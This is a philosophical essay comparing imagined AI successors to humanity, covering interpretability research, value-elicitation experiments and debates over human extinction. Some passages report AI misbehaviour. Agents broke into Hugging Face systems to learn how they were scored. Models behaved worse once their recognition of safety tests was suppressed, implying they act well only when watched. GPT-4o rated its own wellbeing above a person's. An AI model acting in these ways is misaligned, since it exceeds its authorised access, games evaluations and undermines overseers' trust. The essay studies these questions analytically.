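Carlsmith's 2025 essay is a partly reassuring reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AIs with alien motives to take over the world and make it worthless. Carlsmith grants that such AIs would behave strangely in some situations. But he argues that an AI meant to follow instructions needs to behave acceptably only in the situations it actually meets, where its strangeness may never cause a disaster. He compares it to software that recognises cats, which sorts most new photographs correctly even though a doctored picture that would fool no human can fool it.

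He also suspects that recognising something takes less precision than maximising it. Software that has learned a slightly wrong concept of a cat can still find nearly all the cats in an album, but the possible picture it scores as most catlike might not look like a cat to a person. In a talk in December 2025 he admitted that a chatbot asked for such a picture draws an ordinary cat, though he thought a search of the software's inner workings might turn up something odder. He hopes AIs will use honesty to recognise and reject dishonest actions, rather than search for the most honest action imaginable.

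This comfort depends on people being there to give instructions and correct mistakes. Carlsmith does not extend it to what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one that people could trust to shape the whole future without ever accepting correction. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a mind pursuing its long-term goals as hard as it can would ruin the future if its values were slightly wrong. An AI acting for people for all time would have to stay reliable through every change in its own psychology, a standard he describes as intimidating.

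Once the last resident has died, no human can correct either successor. Suppose a successor faces a hundred new moral questions and has a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong on each, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37 per cent. If humans caught and reversed nine mistakes in ten, the chance would be 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 90 per cent, but even with this correction it would fall to 37 per cent after a thousand questions. Real mistakes would not be independent, because a mind uses its earlier answers as precedents.

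Successor B is less vulnerable than these figures suggest. It treats its promises as limits on what it may do, so it doesn't push one goal to the extreme, and its members could criticise one another. But critics who reflect in the same way may have the same blind spots, so a civilisation that was too willing to make exceptions might never notice. The humanlike successor's critics would also have blind spots, but these would more often be ones humans share.

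Those human blind spots are already a serious problem. Carlsmith asked his audience how they would feel about a human with unlimited power over the universe, and his own answer was "not great". He thinks giving anyone that much power, human or not, is dangerous.

### Would humans agree with one another?

The humanlike successor would be a safer choice if human ways of reflecting led everyone to the same values. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks whether they do. Two goals that are satisfied by the same ordinary options can require very different ones when a powerful mind searches every possible option for the best. Yudkowsky's worry about the fragility of value relies on this kind of reasoning, which isn't limited to AIs. Humans share genes, bodies and a type of brain, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to keep their goals aligned.

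Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe that repeated one perfect experience forever, or one where people lived in blissful simulations. Yudkowsky counts both as ruined futures. The two sides might agree after reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Carlsmith borrows an image from the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines near San Francisco. A passenger can take any of the lines between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers likewise agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they might build very different universes if they had the power. People who are much closer can diverge in the same way. Classical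 utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care above all about preventing suffering. Carlsmith observes that the two groups often think in the same style and read the same blogs, yet with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would seek bliss and the negative utilitarians would seek nothingness.

This weakens any claim that Successor A would be reliable because it reasons as we do. If people who start with nearly the same values can reach very different ones through human methods of reflection, those methods are unlikely to lead Successor A to human values from a more distant start. Its engineers might extend their love of regular curves from rivers to coastlines by reasoning that a human could follow at every step. Humanlike reflection may help a mind keep its values, but Successor A would then be keeping values that differ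 from ours.

Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would do much better with the future than a machine that wanted only paperclips. He does not accept the bleakest version of the argument, on which people should trust only themselves, and perhaps only their present selves, because even small experiences could change them.

Several readers replied on LessWrong, an online forum, that people's goals are more closely tied than the argument assumes. One pointed out that most people care about each other's wishes for their own sake. Another added that if part of what I want is for you to get what you want, our goals will not diverge even at the extremes. A music lover who cares about her deaf neighbour in this way would not turn the whole universe into a concert hall. This seems right, but it depends on her still caring about her neighbour's wishes once she has the power to ignore them.

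Another reader doubted that anyone can reflect well alone, and could imagine making moral progress only among peers with roughly equal power. If that is right, having such peers matters at least as much as having a particular kind of mind. Members of either successor civilisation could argue as equals, but a single humanlike ruler would have no peers.

In a passage quoted in the same discussion, Yudkowsky suggests a test for whether two minds share a moral frame of reference and so still have something to argue about. A psychopath shares one with other people if, once fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about them. Successor A's engineer could be offered a similar pill that would make her care about towns. If she would refuse it with full information, the residents could not persuade her to care, even though she reasons like a human.

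Reflection may not lead even one person to a single set of values. *On the limits of idealized values* lists circularity and indeterminacy among the problems with the popular view that people should value whatever an idealised version of themselves would value. A woman who read novels for ten years and then studied economics for ten might end up with different values than if she had studied economics first. If so, a successor could extend her values faithfully in more than one way, and being humanlike would not make its way the correct one.

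### Judging a mind by analogy

Likeness also affects how well people can check a successor's values before they hand over the world. A man who sees his neighbour sit up all night with a sick dog concludes that she loves it, because he would do that only for a dog he loved. This inference needs the kind of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann described, and he can base them on his own mind when the other mind is humanlike.

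Suppose the residents think there is a 50 per cent chance that a candidate cares about dogs, and they test whether it will give up something valuable to save one. A candidate that cares will always pass. If a candidate that does not care would pass one time in ten, a pass raises the probability that the tested candidate cares to 91 per cent. If such a candidate would pass eight times in ten, perhaps because it wants to impress the residents, a pass raises the probability to only 56 per cent. The residents' experience of people gives them some idea which figure to use for a humanlike candidate. They might have no idea which to use for Successor B, and then they would not know how much they had learned from the test.

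Carlsmith points out that likeness is only one source of confidence. People can trust software to recognise cats because it has done well on thousands of new photographs, even if they don't assume it sees the way they do. Similarly, the residents could gain confidence in Successor B by watching it deal with thousands of unfamiliar problems while they could still stop it.

People would have to test the same mind that would rule. In his talk, Carlsmith imagines a computer emulation of a human brain. People could get to know the emulated person well before giving him an important job, but they should not then give him a drug that increases his intelligence and alters his psychology, because they would have tested a different mind. Even without the drug, judging him by analogy with other people may fail, because most people have never seen how their neighbours would behave with absolute power.

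Familiarity can also make people trust a mind too soon. Residents who watched a Successor A engineer grow fond of a sketch and later admit her mistake would feel that they knew her. They would understand how she thinks, but might wrongly infer from this that she wants what they want and loves their town. They would be less likely to assume this of Successor B, so they might test it more carefully. A comment under Carlsmith's essay on humanlike philosophy similarly warns that an AI may seem philosophically competent without having learned all the important parts of human philosophy. The comment cites no experiment, but the danger is plausible, because con artists rely on people making the same mistake.

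### Other ways to keep human values

If likeness matters because it keeps values intact and makes them easier to check, then anything else that did both would serve just as well. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to eventually be able to extend concepts as humans would, but he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do so. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is also optimistic about the ability, because an AI can plausibly mimic whatever lets humans know things about philosophy. Successor B might well have both the ability and the disposition. It could ask how thoughtful humans would have settled a new question and then settle it that way, much as judges sometimes apply the law of a foreign country.

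Successor B would still have to decide which humans to follow. The comment on competence also argues that people disagree so much that many human ways of doing philosophy must be wrong. Copying all of them would preserve their mistakes, and copying only one tradition would impose it on everyone else. Another reader mentions the Aztecs, whose worldview was also human. This problem is no reason to prefer the humanlike successor, which would also have to reflect like some humans and not others.

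Carlsmith suggests that developers could train AIs on good examples of people extending a concept while making a real decision, and build tools that show how an AI reaches its conclusions. Carlsmith also suggests using emulations of human brains. For example, Successor B might keep emulations of a few residents and ask them whether to wake the dead. Successor B would not need to think like a human itself, but its civilisation would then include some minds that did.

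The advisers might not stay reliable. After a thousand years among Successor B's young, an emulated resident could hold views that would shock her old neighbours. A commenter on LessWrong proposes preventing a powerful mind from learning, so that an empress in the thousandth year of her reign decides by the same policy as on her first day. That would also stop her from learning that she had been wrong. The humanlike successor must also choose whether to allow such learning. If its members redesign their own minds, as Moravec's patient did, their likeness to humans will stop protecting their values once their way of thinking changes.

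How much the residents should care about likeness on these grounds depends on what else they can rely on. If they had to choose a successor next week and couldn't read its thoughts, they would have good reason to choose the humanlike one, as long as they had better evidence that it loved the town than its familiar manner. Most of that reason would disappear if they had two centuries to watch Successor B answer new questions and could correct it when it went wrong.

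## Which imagined successor do present AI systems resemble?

The last residents might have two centuries to watch Successor B. People have had only a few years to watch large language models, but researchers can repeat a test on a model thousands of times, or change one part of the model and see what happens. Their findings cover both how models think and what they value.

### Predicting what people choose

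*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes a language model that predicts human behaviour unusually well. The researchers took a model that had learned from ordinary text and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. In one common type of experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns from the winnings which pays better. Centaur generally predicted the choices of new participants better than the models psychologists had designed for such tasks. It also predicted choices well when the researchers altered a task's rules or the story around it.

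This likeness is at the top of Marr's three levels, since Centaur's outputs match people's but the steps that produce them may not. Someone can likewise predict when a neighbour will leave for work without knowing what wakes him. Binz and colleagues reported that the extra training brought Centaur's internal activity closer to human brain activity. That is some evidence of a deeper likeness, though two systems can match statistically just because both track the same features of a task.

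*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. Such a system could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's makers take for granted functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind is what it does, whatever it is made of. Even a functionalist could want more than matching choices, since what a mind does includes the steps that lead to a choice. For example, Centaur might predict that an engineer will defend her sketch for an afternoon without itself ever growing fond of a sketch.

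### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, directly traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One of two parallel routes produced a rough total, somewhere near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

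The model used neither the schoolchild's method nor the shopkeeper's, but it gave the schoolchild's explanation. This is probably because it learned an effective way to add by predicting the answers to sums, and separately learned to explain addition as people do by predicting their explanations.

People also misdescribe their own thinking. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the model's mistake to choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched the option they picked. They also mention optical illusions that change what people report seeing but not always how they move their hands. However, they think human introspection works mainly for slow, step-by-step calculations. Carrying the one is one of these, and people who say they did it usually did. The model's false account is therefore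 less like human error than it first appears.

The same study also found more familiar methods. *J-Space* (2026), an article for a general audience, mentions the study's work on hidden multi-step reasoning and on planning in poems. Before starting the second line of a couplet, the model picked possible rhymes, then wrote the line to lead to one of them, as many poets do.

### A workspace for thoughts

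People are aware of only a small part of what their brains do. According to global workspace theory, this is because many specialised processes work separately, and only a few of their results enter a shared workspace that all of them can use. For example, a driver who notices a dog in the road can brake, shout, remember the dog and talk about it later.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model passes each piece of text through a series of layers, and at each layer a long list of numbers, h, records its current state. For each layer they calculated

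J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer),

which measures how a small change in the state at that layer affects the final layer, at the same point in the text or later. They averaged over a thousand prompts, to find what a state generally disposes the model to say and ignore effects peculiar to one conversation. Applying J to a state and translating the result into vocabulary gives a short list of words the model is ready to use, even if it never does. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the model's activity that such words can describe the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer.

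The J-space does more than prepare speech. When the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. In another experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and named the franc as the old currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude could still write fluently but struggled with multi-step reasoning.

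Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory and discussed the experiments with Anthropic while they were under way, regard the results as a landmark, but they also list differences. Loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a language model passes information forward through its layers. The model can, however, feed its own words back in as it writes. The J-space can hold about 25 concepts at once, but many of them overlap, and later analysis suggested about six coherent ideas. Human working memory is usually said to hold three or four items. Claude did somewhat worse at arithmetic when asked to hold a concept in mind at the same time, so its capacity is limited, though the limits may differ from human ones.

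This likeness is in how information moves around the system, which is closer to the middle of Marr's levels than anything found in Centaur. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the model shares many of the workspace's functions and some of its architecture, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences. Their method is also biased towards familiar concepts, because it can find only those that match words in the model's vocabulary, mostly single words. If the rest of the model's activity contained quantities like Successor B's, for which no human language has words, the method would miss them.

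Present models seem to think more like Successor B than Successor A, though less strangely than B. They have something like inner words, and they often reason in sentences before answering. But they add numbers in an unfamiliar way and can attend to the first line of a long conversation as directly as to the last. Dehaene and Naccache point out that a conversation leaves no lasting change in a model's connections. A model that promised a resident to look after her grave would have no memory of the promise the next day unless somebody gave it notes.

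### What models choose

To find out what models want, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that

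probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84 per cent of the time. This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. The largest models also preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three that the researchers sampled.

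An AI system can have consistent preferences that are not humane. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices OpenAI's GPT-4o made about saving different numbers of people that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Other results looked more human. For example, GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically, as people do when they prefer 100 today to 110 tomorrow.

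If someone asks GPT-4o directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's. It could be hiding what it values, or it could disown these preferences on reflection, just as a man who instinctively trusts people with his own accent may sincerely reject the idea that they matter more. We cannot tell which is true from its choices alone, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are as coherent as they seem. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. For example, a model that chooses a wall protecting a town from most floods over a new concert hall should also choose a wall protecting it from all floods over the hall. Ajayi and colleagues compared every version with 30 other outcomes and counted the cases in which a model's preference never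 weakened as the versions improved.

| OpenAI model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure, but it is also lenient because it passes preferences that never change. Larger models did not reliably do better, since the mid-sized one did best, but reasoning improved the results of all three. If reasoning before answering is a crude form of reflection, then reflection made these models' preferences more coherent. This makes it more plausible that the models have values, but it does not show that those values are human, because Successor A's preferences would also be coherent.

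### Preferences that do not motivate

A person who cares about something usually makes an effort for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They ranked the preferences of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94 per cent of the models' further choices. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, the sponsor would fund a particular cause. Other models, which did not know the cause, judged the entries in pairs.

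| First version compared with second | Wins for the first |
|---|---|
| A cause the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to try hard, or no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", or "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% |

Chance would give 50 per cent, so the models could write better or worse when something prompted them to. But their favourite causes had no detectable effect on how well they wrote. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence of goals that motivate it in other situations.

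The result is less damning than it sounds, because many of the causes involved saving lives and differed only in whose lives. A conscientious translator would work equally hard for a Peruvian charity and a Polish one, even if she would pick one of them when forced to. The work was also no better for a favourite cause than for no cause at all, which is more telling. Harmful causes did make the work worse, which suggests that some values affect conduct. But the researchers chose those causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the effect may be a learned reluctance limited to similar requests.

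### Whose values?

When models express values, they express some people's values more than others'. Mazeika and colleagues had models rank 150 policies for the United States and found that most models' rankings were similar, which fits earlier reports that models lean left. They compared these rankings with politicians' rankings, but a language model had simulated the politicians' rankings, so the comparison is only as accurate as the simulations.

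Larger models also agreed more with one another across the whole range of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because they learned from much of the same text. If so, agreement among many models is weak evidence that humanity as a whole shares their views. The text also over-represents people who write a lot. Developers' later choices also affect a model's values. When Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, based on US census data, its political bias fell.

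*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports Rozen and colleagues' finding that how consistent a model's values look depends heavily on how researchers elicit them. Two other teams found large gaps between the values models state and the options they choose. People have such gaps too, so a comparison would be more informative if it gave people and models the same questions and the same chances to act.

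### Agents that wanted to know their score

An incident in July 2026 gives rare evidence of how AI systems acted when nobody had asked them about their values. During a test of hacking skill, several hundred agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in how an automatic scorer would mark their work, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Many recognised that the break-in was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. An AI system sorted the motives, and METR had no time to check its work closely.

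The agents wrote about peers, fairness and consent, and a few gave up their own chance of a good mark to help the rest. A human reader can understand all of this, as the last resident could understand a Successor A engineer. Their aim is harder to identify. A student who breaks into an examiner's office probably wants the degree and the job it leads to, but the agents had no career to gain. They may have valued a high score for its own sake, or just been finishing the task the way they had learned to. We can't tell which from their written reasoning, because a model can say it carried the one when adding two numbers even if it didn't. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

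### Strange drives or human concepts

Yudkowsky and Soares would expect conduct like this. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* restates their view that present training methods produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward. They often compare training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants but gave people a taste for sugar rather than a wish to spread their genes. People now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain no nourishment. Similarly, a model that earned reward by being helpful might come to want some feature that usually went with helpfulness, and seek it in forms nobody would recognise as help.

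Carlsmith thinks the comparison overlooks an important difference. Natural selection could not make early humans care about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and harm from human text before developers begin rewarding them for good behaviour, so this later training can give them motives based on concepts they already have. He concedes that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks a concept learned early is more likely to shape the model's motives.

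He also accuses pessimists of counting evidence selectively. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, many took this as evidence that alignment is hard, but they rarely take chatbots' long stretches of good behavior as evidence that it is easy. When models have misbehaved, their goals have mostly been ones that humans can understand, such as finishing a task or staying in operation. The July incident came after his essay and fits that pattern, because wanting to know how one will be marked is easy to understand. It also fits the opposing view, since a system trained by reward might come to care too much about its scorer.

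The two sides are closer than this suggests. Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that the motives of current models would turn out to be alien if people really understood how the models make decisions, and he finds some of the private reasoning that researchers have published creepy. But he rejects the inference from unfamiliar machinery to unfamiliar motives. Human behaviour also comes from a tangle of mechanisms, and he would judge likeness by how the whole system behaves, especially in situations unlike its training. By that standard, Claude's odd way of adding numbers is no reason to think it has odd values. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the standard and still say that the situations tested so far lack the most important feature, real power over people.

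### Humanlike talk with neither likeness

A system that talked like a person could still have an entirely unfamiliar mind. To predict what people write, it needs to represent what causes them to write it, but it can do so without sharing those causes. Dehaene and Naccache describe a model trained only on written records of chess games. A researcher found that it encoded the chessboard and an estimate of the opponent's skill. The model did more than copy moves, but estimating a player's skill did not require it to think as the player did. A model trained on letters from grieving widows might similarly represent grief accurately without feeling it.

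Some researchers think of a chatbot's character as a role, one of many the model could play. Ajayi and colleagues cite this view, but also later work suggesting that the characters correspond to stable internal patterns and aren't just superficial. Gurnee and colleagues likewise found that after Anthropic trained Claude to act as an assistant, concern for a user could appear in the J-space while the model was still reading the user's message. So the model resembles humans in more than what it says, at least in the concepts it uses. This makes a wholly unfamiliar mind less likely but doesn't rule one out, because a model may represent concern without caring, just as an actor playing a doctor may think "the patient is in danger" at the right moment without wanting to practise medicine.

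### Telling the readings apart

Since models clearly know a great deal about human values, a useful test has to separate knowing a value from acting on it. Researchers could adapt the Spanish experiment by giving a model an unfamiliar job in which lying would help it succeed, and replacing "lie" in its J-space with "joke" whenever it considered lying. If the human concept of lying is what restrains the model, it should now deceive people more often. If other drives produce its honesty, it should describe the lie as a joke and still not tell it, just as Claude called the passage French and went on writing Spanish. The job has to be unfamiliar because honesty can also be a habit, which isn't a sign of alien values. A practised bookkeeper, for example, enters the right figure without thinking about lying.

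An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes close. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its conduct then improved even when nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the implanted concepts from its J-space. In this case, concepts that people can name affected what the model did. This favours Carlsmith's reading, though the experiment covered only one training method, and the company that made the model ran it.

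A second test would compare how people and a model extend their values to new cases, which is Carlsmith's own standard. Suppose people agree with one another on 90 per cent of familiar moral questions and 85 per cent of strange ones. A model that agreed with people at about the same two rates would have extended their values much as they do. If its agreement fell from 90 to 60 per cent, the likeness would have been shallow. The questions should call for actions as well as opinions, and some should reward the model for acting badly, because strange drives and human values would otherwise lead to the same behaviour.

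Either test could mislead if the model recognised it as a test. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in Claude's J-space during safety evaluations, and removing them could bring out previously hidden bad behaviour. Researchers would need to run each test twice, once with that recognition suppressed. The last residents would have reason to worry about the graves if the model kept its promises only when it suspected that someone was watching.

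## Views on which neither likeness decides the matter

Even if the tests worked perfectly and the last residents knew exactly how each candidate thinks and what it values, some people would still say the residents had studied the wrong things. In their view, a successor's claim on the world doesn't depend on how closely it resembles us.

### A species that matches us by chance

A species in a distant galaxy could evolve to match humans in both thought and values. Its members would remember a flood as a series of scenes and recognize their mistakes the next morning. They would bury their dead, love their pets and keep old books. Neither species would know the other existed, and life on the distant planet would go on as usual when the last person on Earth died.

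Unlike Successor A and Successor B, this twin species has both likenesses, yet humanity doesn't seem to continue in it. If it did, humanity would have been safe all along, whatever people on Earth did. Similarly, having an exact double in another country would not let a man survive his own death.

The twins would preserve some things people might have had reason to care about, but not others. A resident who wanted music and friendship to exist somewhere could be glad of the twins, but one who wanted this library to survive, as Cohen wanted to keep particular valuable things, would gain nothing from a similar library in another galaxy. The twins may also make a very good future, though they would have made it anyway.

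So a successor needs some connection to us before humanity can go on in it, but descent, the obvious candidate, is not enough either. In 1951 doctors took cells from a tumour in Henrietta Lacks, an American patient who died that year, and laboratories have kept the descendants of those cells dividing ever since. If the cells outlived every person, hardly anyone would say that humanity had survived.

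The philosopher Johann Frick imagines a less extreme case, which Elizabeth Finneron-Burns discusses in *‘Humanity’*. Humans go on existing, but each generation starts from scratch and doesn't know that the previous one lived. Frick thinks the species survives but much of what we mean by humanity is lost. If he is right, generations need to be linked by some knowledge of those who came before them as well as by birth.

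Teaching is also a link, so the twins could acquire one. Suppose one of their ships lands by the river a century after the last resident died. The crew learn to read the books, mend the cemetery wall and argue about *Antigone*. After a few generations, the twins might have a fair claim to continue humanity. They had no such claim when the ship landed, although their minds and values were the same then.

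Hanson sometimes seems to rely on descent alone, as when he calls AIs our descendants. Since humans built both successors, anyone who relied on descent alone would have to accept both of them and the complete stranger.

### Who counts as humanity

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord combines descent with moral agency. He writes that if we "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", his use of "humanity" should include them. This leaves out the twins, since nobody on Earth gave rise to them. In a passage reproduced in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord says he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments, not because he thinks only humans count. If humans failed, he argues, the push towards what is just would vanish from the world.

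Ord's definition of humanity and his reason for it give different results for the twins. The twins respond to moral reasons as well as we do, so if they outlived us, the push towards justice would survive. They would protect much of what Ord wants to protect, but his definition would not count them as humanity.

Successor B is a moral agent by any ordinary standard, so Ord should count it as humanity. Successor A is harder to classify. Its engineers can follow a moral argument, which may be all Ord requires. But if responding to moral reasons means being moved by them, engineers who flood a town without regret may not qualify. Korsgaard would say their own reasoning commits them to caring, and Street would say it doesn't, so Ord's definition does not avoid their dispute.

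Other writers define humanity even more broadly. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which covers both successors and the complete stranger. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill apply "human" to any descendants, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. Both successors probably qualify, because they are conscious and as capable as people.

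Torres objects that such definitions hide disagreements. If an AI killed every member of our species and carried on by itself, this would not count as human extinction under Bostrom's definition. Two people can therefore agree that we should avoid human extinction even though one of them is trying to build a species to replace us.

In an article for Salon (2023), Torres had already proposed more precise terms. Terminal extinction occurs if our species dies out forever, final extinction if it also leaves no successors, and normative extinction if we have successors but they lack some attribute or capacity. In the story of the river, terminal extinction happens whichever successor takes over, and final extinction doesn't happen at all. Whether normative extinction happens depends on which attribute a person thinks is essential. It happens under Successor A if that attribute is concern for others,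 and under Successor B if it is the ability to hear a tune one note after another. The term is useful because people have to name the attribute when they apply it, but its definition doesn't specify which attribute is essential.

### Keeping humans

Finneron-Burns rejects the wide definitions. She thinks humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. If a virus took away everyone's ability to reason, our species would survive but humanity would not. Humanity would also end if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything humans can. On her account, neither successor would continue humanity, and neither would an uploaded person. She adds that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than humans going extinct.

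She accepts that she has to explain why bodies matter, since people mostly admire humanity for what humans do. Drawing on Williams, she answers that it matters to us that our own kind writes the music.

That may explain why people would prefer human successors, but it doesn't show that having other successors is no better than having none. A baker may want his daughter to take over the shop and still prefer that a stranger run it than that it close. The residents could wish for human heirs and still be glad that Successor B would keep the library open.

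Some opponents of successionism defend human survival without defining humanity. One tells a parable in which a stranger offers a woman walking in a forest something better, with more of whatever she likes about forests. She mentions the smell, the rustling and the insects, and each time he promises a plastic or mechanical version that has more of it. She doesn't have to accept just because she can't list everything she would lose. Likewise, people who can't define love or meaning may still refuse to make way for a being that supposedly has more of both. They may keep their place in the world because it is theirs, as a family may keep its house without proving to a developer that this is the best use of the land.

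Two readers objected that forests can be improved. One sided with the stranger. The other thought a plastic forest would obviously be worse, but pointed out that today's forests are not untouched either. By his figures, loggers have cut 96 per cent of the old-growth redwood forest on the American West Coast. He described a better forest, with trees as tall as redwoods, peaches and walnuts to pick, walkways in the canopy, and bears that never attack anyone. He wouldn't want it to replace every forest, but he would be delighted if it existed somewhere. The objection is that if technology can improve a forest, it might also produce better inhabitants for the world than we are.

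The same reader also objected to the idea that people may hold their ground without justifying themselves, because an AI or the founders of the companies that want to build it could claim that right over the whole universe. This objection goes too far, since keeping one's own house is different from taking everyone else's. But the right to stay helps only people who want to stay, and in the story people freely chose to have fewer children. Someone who accepts the parable could oppose forcing either successor on the residents, and might urge them to have more children, but would have little to say about which successor should get the town once the residents were gone.

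On Torres's own position, the choice of successor matters even less to how bad the end of humanity is. On this position, which Torres calls an equivalence view, human extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. If people freely stop having children and nobody suffers as a result, their extinction is not bad. In the story, then, the end of humanity is not bad under either successor. Drowning the dogs is still wrong, but it would be just as wrong if humans were still alive.

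Many philosophers believe that extinction brings further losses, and for them a successor matters because it may prevent some of these. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that after our extinction the dead would die a second time, because nobody would remember them. Successor B guards against this by keeping the books and the graves. Successor A remembers floods very well but lets the river destroy the records of the people who lived there. Unfinished work, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, might also be lost, though either successor could finish it if it wanted to.

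### Lists of good qualities

Other people would accept the end of the human species if its replacements were good enough. Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), describes one future he would accept and one he wouldn't. In the first, AIs colonise the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments and make art that we could no more understand than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In the second, an unconscious machine turns the galaxy into paperclips.

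His answer depends on several qualities. He wants the AIs to be conscious, and he worries that only a few kinds of information processing may be. He would like them to be individuals rather than a single hive mind. He also hopes they will have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Any ambitious machine will study physics because physics is useful, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and a machine built for one purpose might have none.

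Successor A does surprisingly well by these standards. It is conscious, its engineers are individuals, and a mind that thinks as humans do would probably have curiosity and some form of music. Successor B is also conscious, and it raises young and loves them, but it may never enjoy a symphony. Someone who treated the list as a checklist might therefore prefer Successor A, even though it floods the town. Alexander would probably disagree, because he also cares about how successors behave. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. Although the aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams like ours, he thinks we should fight them, because people have rights to life, liberty and property. He also thinks that wanting to kill us would make the aliens less superior than they believed.

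The succession in the story is peaceful, which removes that reason for resistance, although Successor A's treatment of the dogs suggests how it might treat anyone else in its way. The list also still involves likeness to humans, since humans value art, philosophy and curiosity, and Alexander wants to be able to recognise the AIs' hopes as hopes.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, set fewer requirements. They argue that humans facing extinction should try to pass on their value to artificial heirs, which should at least be sentient or rational. They suggest humanoid robots that imitate our main characteristics, with an algorithm to help choose those characteristics. They think even heirs without experiences could preserve human knowledge as a gift to any aliens who came to Earth. Both successors easily meet the minimum of being sentient or rational, so it doesn't favour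 either one.

Faggella, who organised the symposium on worthy successors, is more ambitious. A critic says he regards the hope of keeping humans, or anything like them, in charge as a fantasy of an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". He wants what he calls "potentia" to grow, and thinks that human love and happiness are trivial beside what is possible. He doesn't welcome every succession, though. In a conversation recorded in January 2026, Wright and Faggella (*AI After Us*) discuss whether it matters if AI is sentient and which succession scenarios to avoid. By Faggella's standard, the residents should ask which successor is likelier to keep developing into something greater. He might find both Successor A's attachment to regular curves and Successor B's attachment to old graves provincial.

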